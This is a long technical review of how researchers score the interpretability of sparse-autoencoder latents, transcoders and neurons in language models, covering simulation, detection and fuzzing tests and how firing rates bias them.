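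The quality of the fit may matter more than the amount of data. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, single out this scikit-learn baseline as an example of ICA without the adjustments that language-model activations need. When they ran the standard algorithm on a million raw activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, it converged by the usual test in only 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling each activation vector to length one raised that to 8, and a test that tolerates a few unstable components raised it to 10.

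With the improved procedure, Liu and Han drew 150 components at random from three models, and annotators gave 127 of them a high-confidence label. Unlike GPT-4, which had only five fragments, the annotators could test their ideas on new sentences. Liu and Han did not compute simulation scores or study Pythia, so their results do not show how a well-fitted ICA would have scored in the 2023 comparison. They do make ICA's tie in layer 4 harder to dismiss, because that tie may have come from a poorly fitted ICA.

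ICA was still the best of the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is because it searches for directions with heavy-tailed distributions. The combined interference from many other features should look roughly like a bell curve, so a direction that carries a real feature should stand out by its heavy tails. Across their dictionaries, a latent's score correlated weakly and positively with kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. The correlation is given as 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in its table.

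Liu and Han suggest that heavy-tailed units may also score well partly because they are local, meaning that they depend on few preceding tokens. They measured how many preceding tokens each ICA component needed before it responded as it did in the full text. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A unit that responds to a single word shows its pattern plainly in the top fragments, so an explainer can describe it easily. Some of the autoencoders' lead could have the same cause, though not all of their latents were local, since some reportedly responded to broad contexts such as German or medical text.

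### Sparsity and negative activations

A direction without an offset is positive for every activation on one side of a plane through the origin, often about half of all tokens. A latent has a learned offset, in practice always negative, that keeps it at zero unless the activation is strong. The latents' scores might therefore come from the offset rather than from better directions.

The forum report tested whether the negative offset explained the latents' higher scores in the MLP layer. Adding a proportionate negative offset to random directions did not noticeably raise their top-and-random scores. The latents still scored well above neurons and random directions on the same measure after their offset was removed, although they became nearly useless for predicting variation in random fragments.

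For the residual stream, the paper added a more direct control that allowed only $K$ of the PCA or ICA directions to be active on any token, with $K$ set to the average number of active latents in a dictionary of 512 for that layer. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the latents' lead. The control equalises the average firing rate but not its distribution across directions. If the control keeps the $K$ largest values, the first principal components will still be active on most tokens because they have the most variance. The paper applied this control only to PCA and ICA, but EleutherAI later made neurons equally sparse.

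PCA is also a poor sparse code, regardless of how interpretable its components are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared PCA with sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, using 64 coefficients per token and excluding the first principal component. Even with the best 64 components chosen for each token, PCA left 21% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for a standard sparse autoencoder.

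The treatment of negative activations is a less visible problem. The team replaced them with zeros for random directions and the residual-stream basis. It describes PCA directions as active on only one side, which suggests it did the same for them. Autoencoder latents lose nothing this way, because training has already fixed which side is meaningful, but the sign of an ICA or PCA direction is arbitrary. One of Liu and Han's components scores around −22 on the word "after" and near zero on close alternatives such as "when". Zeroing the negative side would delete this pattern and leave the explainer with noise. Liu and Han avoid this in their benchmark comparisons by splitting each component into a positive and a negative unit.

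The default basis has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a residual-stream dimension to compare with a latent that fires on apostrophes. They looked for the dimensions with the most extreme values on an apostrophe and chose one of the most negative.

### Residual-stream dimensions as "neurons"

An MLP neuron passes through its own non-linear function, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Single entries of the residual stream have no such function, and the paper says there is little reason to expect features to align with them. Transformers do tend to store some information along these axes, possibly because of rounding in the optimiser, and the forum report found that the layer 2 axes scored well above random directions. The paper, however, found them no more interpretable than random directions. If so, beating the default basis in the residual stream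 is little evidence that a method would beat MLP neurons.

The MLP results are the proper comparison with neurons, and "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" describes them as a mixed success. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, except in the early layers. The average score for latents therefore covers only those that remained active after training, while the neurons were not selected this way.

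### Evidence that did not depend on the score

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents could isolate a behaviour. Pythia-410M read sentences in which one person gives something to another, and had to supply the recipient's name. The team ran the model on a version with a different name, saved the latents' activations $\bar c_j$, and used them to edit the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ on the original sentence:

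$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\sum_{j\in F}(\bar c_j-c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the original activation of latent $j$, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is its direction, and $F$ is the set of latents swapped. Producing the same shift towards the other sentence's predictions took fewer latents than principal components, and swapping latents changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have these advantages over PCA, which supports the claim that sparsity helps in finding useful directions. The comparison covered one task, and PCA was the only method tested other than the dictionaries.

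Case studies supported the same conclusion. Removing the apostrophe latent mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to a following "s", and separate latents responded to apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The researchers had searched for these examples, so the case studies show that clean latents exist but not how common they are.

The dictionaries also missed some of the information the model used. Replacing Pythia-70M's layer 2 activations with a dictionary's reconstruction of them raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 25 to 40. A mean explanation score doesn't measure this loss because it covers only the latents in the dictionary.

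## Anthropic's one-layer model: sampling the whole activation range

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a one-layer transformer. They thought researchers, themselves included, had paid too much attention to the passages that activate a unit most, so they tested units across the whole range of their activations. Latents scored higher than neurons in all three comparisons: a blinded human rating, a simulation test and a test of predicted output tokens.

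The baseline was the 512 neurons of the model's MLP layer, so the doubts about residual-stream coordinates in the Pythia study don't apply here. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile and the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used. Most of the analysis concerns the dictionary of 4,096 latents.

### Why the strongest passages can mislead

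A polysemantic neuron can seem to have only one meaning at the top of its activation range if that meaning produces stronger activations than the others. Suppose a neuron activates at 8 and 10 on Korean text, and at 2, 4 and 6 on HTTP requests. Anyone who reads only the passages that activate it most strongly will conclude that it detects Korean.

Top-and-random scoring does not reliably correct this mistake. Bricken and colleagues objected that a sparse unit is inactive on most random passages, so the test mostly measures whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. The forum report on Pythia had criticised the same method for inflating the scores of units that are active most of the time. The new objection applies to units that rarely fire, which include most latents.

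A small example comparing the neuron above with a latent that fires only on Korean shows what sampling the whole range adds. Each has ten passages that activate it, two at each of the strengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and ten that do not. The explanation of both is "Korean text", and the scorer predicts 10 for every Korean passage and 0 for everything else. The score is the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, with tied values given their average rank.

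Both units score 0.94 on the four passages with the strongest activations and four with no activation. On all twenty passages, the clean latent scores 0.93, but the polysemantic neuron scores 0.74 because its explanation doesn't cover the six passages with HTTP requests.

### The human rating

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated neurons and latents without being told which was which. The team divided each unit's range, from zero to its largest activation, into 11 equal-width intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of the unit from all the intervals and then scored intervals separately against it.

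The rubric had five ratings:

- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the output tokens that the unit promotes fit it (0 to 3)
- whether any output tokens that did not fit had clearly weaker effects than those that did (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth rating does not apply when all the output tokens fit. The team considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8, but called that threshold very subjective.

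Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form any hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12. Confidence, input fit and specificity add up to at most 11, so a score of 12 must include at least one point for output tokens.

Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the effective sample is smaller than 412. The scores are not independent, because each unit has about two and a half intervals on average, all scored using the same interpretation. The reliance on a single rater is a bigger weakness. Jermyn was an author and had helped write the rubric, and no second rater checked how far another person would agree with him. Blinding may not have hidden much either, since neurons are active far more often than latents, and an experienced rater could probably guess which kind of unit he was scoring.

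### The simulation test

Because human rating is slow, the team used Anthropic's Claude 2 as both explainer and scorer for a larger test. Each passage was nine tokens long. The explainer and the scorer saw different passages, drawn from four sources:

| Source of the passages | For the explanation | For the test |
|---|---|---|
| Top activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two passages each | 24 | 24 |
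| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Top activating tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The last source contains near misses. If a latent fires on "the" in writing about machine learning, for example, these passages contain "the" in other kinds of text, and the explanation "the word 'the'" will wrongly predict activation in them. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's random passages rarely exposed explanations that were too broad. In Anthropic's test, a third of the passages could expose them, at least when the explanation names the right token but leaves out the context.

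The explainer also received the output tokens that the unit promotes and suppresses most, a label for each passage's interval, and eight worked examples written by people. Activations were whole numbers from 0 to 9. The scorer received the explanation and all 60 passages, shuffled and without labels, and predicted every activation in one reply. Each unit's score was the Spearman correlation between its 540 predicted activations and the true ones.

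Claude explained and predicted latents significantly better than neurons. Pearson correlation, which the team computed for comparison with OpenAI's results, gave almost the same distributions. However, latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than latents from the original model.

Claude's constant predictions were usually all zeros. The team gave constant predictions a score of zero, which is reasonable for this sample because half the passages come from the unit's active range, and an all-zero prediction misses all of it. On purely random text, the same prediction could be almost entirely correct for a sparse latent, so a score of zero would be harder to justify.

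Claude sometimes left out the tags marking its final explanation, so the scorer received its whole chain of reasoning, which could mention specific words that activate the unit. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of latents, so any benefit from the extra text would have gone to neurons more often. The team found no significant difference in scores between long and short explanations.

The test did not control for firing rate. On average, 46% of a neuron's activations in the random passages were above zero, compared with 12% of a latent's. The scorer therefore had to rank many positive values for a typical neuron, whereas for a latent it could get most tokens right by predicting zero. Sampling across intervals includes weak activations in the test, but it does not make the two prediction tasks equally hard.

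### Importance weighting

Half the passages in the test come from a unit's active range, so a sparse latent fires much more often in them than in ordinary text. A correlation on this sample does not measure how well the explanation would predict the latent in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each token according to how common its kind of passage is. Tokens from random passages have a weight of 1, and tokens from passages in interval $k$ have a weight of

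$$w_k=\rho\,p_k ,$$

where $\rho$ is the unit's firing rate and $p_k$ is the share of its non-zero activations that fall in that interval. If 90% of its firing is weak and 10% strong, a weak example counts nine times as much as a strong one.

If a latent fires on one token in a thousand, always at the same strength, there is only one interval and $p_k=1$. Suppose the test has 100 tokens on which the latent fires and 100 random tokens on which it is silent, so it is active on half the unweighted sample. Weighting gives the active tokens a total weight of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, compared with 100 for the silent ones, which restores the true rate of about one in a thousand.

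Now compare two explanations. A broad one leads the scorer to flag 90 of the 100 active tokens but also 2 of the silent ones. A narrow one leads it to flag only 50 of the active tokens and none of the silent ones. When activations and predictions are both yes or no, the correlation is

$$r=(h-f)\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{q(1-q)}},\qquad q=\rho h+(1-\rho)f ,$$

where $h$ is the share of active tokens flagged, $f$ is the share of silent tokens flagged, and $\rho$ is now the share of active tokens in the sample, after any weighting.

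| Explanation | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ($h=0.9$, $f=0.02$) | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Narrow ($h=0.5$, $f=0$) | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The broad explanation's low weighted score is justified, because silent tokens are so common in ordinary text that about 96% of the tokens it flags would be false alarms. But weighting also reverses the order of the two explanations, so the narrow one now scores higher even though it misses half of the latent's activity. The paper warns that weighting heavily penalises even a small rate of false alarms and favours overly restrictive explanations that let the scorer predict zero nearly everywhere.

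Weighting also lowers latents' scores more than neurons'. A neuron that fires on 46% of tokens would still score 0.89 with the broad explanation's hit and false-alarm rates, while the rare latent drops to 0.19. The team found the same pattern in its data: with weights, many latents scored very close to zero, while neurons were less affected. It suggested that because neurons fire often in random text, that text tests an explanation on both what the neuron fires for and what it does not. The size of the latents' lead in the simulation test therefore depends on whether the score is for ordinary text or, as in the main result, for a sample with plenty of activity.

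Two details make the weighted scores hard to interpret. The paper says latents typically fire at rates between one in a thousand and one in a million, so a latent should be inactive on truly random text more than 99.9% of the time, not 88%. This suggests that the random passages may not have been a plain sample of the corpus. The near misses also received the same weight as passages in the top interval, and for a rare latent that weight is close to zero. The word "the" is very common in text that isn't about machine learning, so an accurate correction would have given those passages much more weight.

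### Predicting the output tokens

The third comparison used the same explanations to predict a unit's effect on the model's output. In a one-layer model, this effect is approximately linear, so researchers can calculate from the weights how much a unit raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Claude received 100 tokens per unit and judged whether each could plausibly come next when the unit fires. Half were random, and half ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the tokens that the unit promotes most. The test excluded the top ten because the explainer had already received them.

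Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The average was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, and the medians were 74% and 53%. With 100 tokens per unit, a guesser's accuracy would vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, so the median neuron's explanation was hardly distinguishable from guessing. The average for neurons was higher than the median, which suggests that a minority did considerably better.

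The autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' activations, without information about how the rest of the model uses them. This training would not directly make a latent's output tokens coherent, so their coherence is evidence that the latents matter to the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence that an interpretation of a latent's inputs also predicts its outputs, because the explainer had seen the ten most promoted tokens. It could have described those tokens, and the description would also fit the next fifty if they were similar. Using an explanation written from input passages alone would have been a stricter test.

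### Excluded latents and the choice of model

Bricken and colleagues left out 460 dead or nearly silent latents, which make up 11% of the dictionary. They found that almost none of the nearly silent ones were interpretable and suspected that these were a by-product of training. As in the Pythia study, the neurons were not filtered this way.

Excluding 460 latents cannot explain the result in this dictionary. If all of them had scored 50% in the output test, the average for latents would have dropped only from 74% to about 71%. The median human rating would have moved to roughly the 44th percentile of the remaining latents.

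The same rule could matter much more for other dictionaries. In a replication published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, the outside researcher Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. But more than half of all the latents belonged to a cluster whose members each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. An average that left out this cluster would cover less than half of the dictionary.

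As in the Pythia study, the scores also don't measure what the dictionary misses. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's improvement in prediction. The team suggests replacing the real activations with ones simulated from the explanations, which would test the dictionary and its explanations together. They estimate that doing this naively for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens.

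Using a one-layer model reduced the compute this work needed and made the output effects easy to calculate, but it also limits how far the results extend. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the approximately linear route from this layer to the output makes their results less likely to generalise to deeper models, though the Pythia study partly reassured them. They found a striking number of latents for particular tokens in particular contexts. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". Such latents should suit an explainer that reads nine-token passages and a test whose near misses repeat the same token. Latents in a deeper network may depend on longer stretches of text.

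### Weak activations

In Jermyn's ratings, a latent's stronger activations fitted its overall interpretation better than its weaker ones. The team separately examined a latent for Arabic script and found a large difference. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The share is 25% among its weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5.

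Bricken and colleagues thought this might mean the latents were not quite right. A latent whose direction is at a slight angle to the one the model uses will respond weakly to unrelated inputs. They also allowed that some of the weak activations might be polysemantic. In other cases, the test was wrong. A latent for DNA sequences often seemed to fire weakly on other text, but most of the apparent errors were DNA that the team's strict automatic check had missed, such as sequences with spaces between the letters.

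The paper argues that strong activations deserve more attention because they affect the model's predictions more. This follows in a one-layer model because a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear in its activation. When activations are weighted by strength, most of the Arabic latent's activity comes from Arabic text. But weak activations matter more to someone who wants to know what it means when the latent is active, because they are so common.

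Equal-width intervals under-represent weak activations. If 90% of a latent's activations lie in the lowest of 11 intervals, sampling equally from each interval takes only one example in eleven from there. Sampling equally from deciles, which each contain the same number of activations, would take nine in ten. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's later work on a much larger model, raises this objection about a latent named after the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the critique, the median text on which that latent is active is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's automated rating. Weighting the active passages by $p_k$ alone would count weak activations in proportion to how often they occur, without the factor $\rho$, which gives almost all the weight to text on which the latent is inactive.

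## EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores, and neurons made equally sparse

Testing an explanation across a unit's whole activation range takes far more passages than the ten OpenAI used, and simulation takes too much compute to do that for a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI proposed tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing, and used them to compare latents with neurons. To make the comparison fairer, they counted only the few most active neurons on each token as firing. The latents still scored much higher. It is hard to say how much of that lead comes from firing rate, because it affects both the difficulty of the test and what a unit can mean.

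### Yes-or-no questions in place of simulation

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 test passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, costs about $590 by detection and about $680 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer makes all its predictions in one run, and $18,700 if it predicts one token at a time. Providers of the strongest closed models do not release the probabilities that the one-run method needs, so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, simulation would cost about $219,000 and detection $5,500.

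The group's case for treating explanations as classifiers also rests on sparsity. A latent is zero on nearly all tokens, so most of the variance in its activation should come from whether it fires rather than from how strongly. Write $\rho$ for its firing rate, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of its non-zero activations. The total variance is $\rho(1-\rho)\mu^2+\rho\sigma^2$. A predictor that outputs $\mu$ when the unit fires and 0 otherwise accounts for the first term, which is a share of

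$$\frac{1-\rho}{(1-\rho)+(\sigma/\mu)^2} .$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, the share is 80% for a very rare latent and 68% for a neuron active on 46% of tokens. If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$, even the rare latent's share falls to 50%. The argument is therefore weaker for units whose activations vary widely in strength, and weaker for neurons than for latents.

In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer reads five passages at a time, in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In fuzzing, it should answer 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation.

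### Surprisal, embedding and intervention scoring

Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes a passage easier to predict. For a passage $x$ and an explanation $z$, a language model computes

$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z),$$

where $\tilde z$ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of silent ones, and the score is the AUC for telling the two groups apart by this difference.

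Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters converts the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score is the AUC from ranking passages by how close their vectors are to the explanation's. This is the cheapest of the tests, at about $50 per 100,000 latents.

Intervention scoring is for explanations of a latent's effect on the output. The researchers increase the latent's activation while the model writes up to eight tokens. The explainer has already described the effect from the tokens whose probabilities rose most on other prompts. If $i$ is text written with the intervention and $g$ is text written without it, the score is

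$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big],$$

or how much more probable the explanation becomes to a scorer that has read the altered text. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so the reputation latent described earlier is probably not the only one that is easier to explain by its effects.

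### How well the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed the simulation score and four of the new scores for 800 explanations of Gemma latents. Separately, people rated 81 explanations on a four-point scale, using 700 passages in all. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
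| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Fuzzing and simulation scores depend on which tokens activate the feature, while embedding and surprisal scores depend on the kind of passage that activates it. Detection falls between the two groups. Fuzzing agreed most closely with human ratings, but the top human rating was that the explanation "describes the activation of the tokens", which may have favoured token-level scores.

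The same explanation can score well on one method and poorly on another. One latent, explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer recognised "is" as such a verb when it was marked. In detection, where nothing is marked, the explanation was of little use because so many passages contain such a verb. Another latent, explained as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a web address but not predict which parts of it would activate the latent. An explanation can therefore score well on fuzzing if it describes the right tokens but omits the context, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend reporting more than one score.

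*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared these scores with intruder detection, a test that needs no explanation. A judge sees several passages on which a latent fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Across 56 latents, detection scores correlated at 0.59 with the accuracy of a language-model judge and at 0.50 with that of human judges. Detection scores therefore share only about a quarter to a third of their variance with a direct test of whether a latent's passages have something in common.

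### Explanations from the strongest passages

The choice of passages shown to the explainer had a modest effect on the scores. With passages from every tenth of the activation range, the median explanation scored 0.77 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. With only the most strongly activating passages, the medians fell to 0.73 and 0.72, while embedding scores rose from 0.68 to 0.70.

These medians combine two opposite effects. Explanations written from the passages that most strongly activate a latent were better at ruling out passages that don't activate it but worse at recognising those that do, and their accuracy fell faster as the activations weakened. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers who both explain and score a latent using its most strongly activating passages would never see this decline.

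### Latents against the most active neurons

Neurons are active on far more tokens than latents are, so Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. They explained and scored these neurons in the same way as latents. The table shows median scores, with the middle half of each distribution in brackets.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
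| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 MLP latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |
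| Untrained autoencoder | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Explanations assigned at random | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

Keeping only the top 32 neurons instead of 256 raised the neurons' scores slightly but left them well below those of the dictionary latents. The larger Gemma dictionary scored about 0.15 higher than the top 32 neurons, while the choice of passages shown to the explainer changed median scores by at most 0.04. The Llama neurons scored no better than the latents of an untrained autoencoder, whose directions are random.

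Keeping 32 neurons per token gives neurons about the same L0 as latents, which narrows the difference in sparsity, but the average neuron still fires more often than the average latent. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so with 32 active at a time, the average neuron fires on one token in 448. If 32 of 262,144 latents are active at a time, the average latent fires on one token in 8,192, about 18 times less often.

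### Sparse autoencoders against transcoders

A transcoder has nearly the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. An autoencoder trained on the output of an MLP layer learns to reconstruct that output from itself. A transcoder receives the layer's input $\mathbf{x}$ and learns to predict its output $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2 .$$

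TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is fixed in advance. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}$, which handles the linear part of the layer's computation.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used fuzzing and detection to score about 500 latents each from sparse autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders. On Pythia-160M, with 32 latents active per token, fuzzing accuracy was 74.6% for autoencoders, 85.4% for transcoders and 86.4% for skip transcoders. Detection accuracy was 70.2%, 78.7% and 80.9%, respectively. Skip transcoders also led on three other models, though their advantage in fuzzing was only 4.1 points on the largest, Gemma 2 2B. Transcoder explanations were more accurate on weak activations and produced fewer false positives.

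The comparison between transcoders and autoencoders is cleaner than the one with neurons because both had the same number of latents and the same $k$, and so the same average firing rate. The spread of firing rates was also similar. The difference in scores could still have other causes. A transcoder's latents read the layer's input, which may suit explanations that describe the input text, while an autoencoder's latents read the layer's output. Higher scores also did not always come with a more faithful replacement for the layer. Replacing the layer in Pythia-160M with a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the autoencoder and 0.73% for the skip transcoder.

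Transcoders also did better than autoencoders in a test that did not use these scores. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer, of which only the eight most active affect the layer's output on any token. Each neuron adds a known direction to the output, so they could check how well each method recovers those directions. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and the closest learned one was 0.709 for a transcoder and 0.465 for an autoencoder. The test favoured the transcoder, because these layers, unlike ordinary MLP layers, have almost exactly the form that a transcoder assumes.

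### How firing rate changes the passages

Suppose that a unit fires on each token independently with probability $p$. The chance that it fires somewhere in a window of 32 tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A unit active on 20% of tokens fires in 99.9% of 32-token windows, and one active on 0.01% of tokens fires in 0.3%. In ten million tokens, or 312,500 windows, the frequent unit is inactive in only about 250 windows, while the rare unit is active in about 1,000. Either unit could therefore be tested for detection on 100 active and 100 inactive windows, but the two tests would be very different.

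The frequent unit is silent in very few windows. Its explanation must describe something that appears in almost every window, and the scorer has to notice when it is missing. A correct explanation such as "nouns" could lead the scorer to answer "yes" nearly every time, which would give a balanced accuracy near 0.5. For the rare unit, almost any window can serve as a silent example. If it fires on the names of enzymes, a random silent window is probably about something unrelated, such as football, so the explanation "science" is enough to tell them apart. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of random silent passages, which Huang and colleagues had also found in OpenAI's test.

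Real units don't fire independently from token to token. A unit that responds to French will be active on long runs of tokens and silent elsewhere, so a unit that fires often usually has more silent windows than the formula gives. The formula still indicates how unequal the comparison with neurons was. The average Llama neuron would fire in 7% of windows with 32 neurons active at a time, and in 44% with 256. The average latent, which fires on one token in 8,192, would fire in 0.4% of windows.

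### How firing rate changes what a score means

Now suppose that the scorer does equally well on both units. It recognises 90% of the tokens on which each unit fires and wrongly flags 5% of those on which it doesn't. Both have a balanced accuracy of ½(0.90 + 0.95) = 0.925. On natural text, the share of flagged tokens on which the unit really fires is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\,\rho}{0.9\,\rho+0.05\,(1-\rho)} .$$

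Precision is 82% with $\rho=0.2$ and 0.2% with $\rho=0.0001$. If someone used the second explanation to find the unit's activity in ordinary text, about 550 of every 551 tokens they flagged would be false alarms.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, does not solve this problem if researchers compute it on equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Both units then have an F1 of 0.92, but on natural text it would be 0.86 for the frequent unit and 0.004 for the rare one.

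Detecting the problem would require a larger sample. For the rare unit to reach a precision of 82%, the scorer could wrongly flag only about two silent tokens in 100,000. If the scorer makes no errors on 100 silent examples, we can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 3%.

Something close to this happens with real latents. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures from chains of amino acids, which serve as its tokens. Ten of the latents they examined each fire preferentially on one amino acid, but fire strongly on at most about 8% of its occurrences, in contexts such as sites that bind zinc. They scored a simulator that predicts activation on every occurrence of that amino acid. Its median correlation for these ten latents was 0.08 on random stretches of protein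 and 0.47 with top-and-random sampling, even though the explanation still left out the context.

A low firing rate can therefore help or hurt a unit's score, depending on the test. It makes a balanced test easier when the silent passages are chosen at random, but it is a large disadvantage when researchers judge explanations by precision on natural text. This is also why Anthropic's importance weighting lowered latents' scores more than neurons'.

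### Scores at different firing rates

Several comparisons suggest that units that fire more often score lower, though not always. In the Gemma results above, the larger dictionary has about eight times as many latents as the smaller one but a similar L0, so its latents fire less often on average. They scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher. In the transcoder study by Paulo and colleagues, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 on Pythia-160M lowered the autoencoder's fuzzing accuracy from 74.6% to 71.8%, but the skip transcoder's stayed around 86%.

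Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, found that weighting latents by firing rate can change which kind scores higher. They trained skip transcoders on the small model SmolLM2-135M, restricting each latent's activation to 0 or 1 so that its strength could carry no information. In a plain average of fuzzing scores, these binary latents equalled or beat ordinary ones in every layer tested. When they weighted each latent by its firing rate, the ordinary ones often scored higher.

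The binary dictionaries had more latents that fire extremely often, and these tended to score poorly. In one layer, the most frequent fired on over half of all tokens, while no latent in the ordinary dictionary fired on more than a tenth. With 32 latents active per token, a latent that fires on half of all tokens accounts for 1.6% of the dictionary's total activity but only 0.003% of a plain average over 32,768 latents. Weighting the average by how often each latent fires therefore measures how well a typical activation can be explained, rather than a typical latent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that their change moved uninterpretable information out of weak activations and into these very frequent latents.

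Comparing units with equal firing rates can hide a difference in interpretability if almost none of the units at those rates are interpretable. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether latents that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained from a different random start are easier to interpret than those that don't. They first compared the most and least stable latents at matched firing rates and found no difference. However, the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They then sampled latents that fire less often. By an intruder test, 9 of the 17 stable latents were interpretable, compared with 8 of the 124 others. They had chosen this band knowing that stability seemed to matter there, so the size of the difference needs to be confirmed on new latents.

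Their study did not include neurons, but a comparison of neurons and latents could run into the same difficulty. Researchers could match the two only where their firing rates overlap. This might leave only the neurons that fire least often and the latents that fire most often, neither of which are typical of their kind.

### Neurons tested by their effects

Some recent work tests neurons by what they do to the model's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for one behaviour. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are", when they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average activation. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, the circuit's faithfulness is

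$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A circuit that works as well as the full model scores 1.

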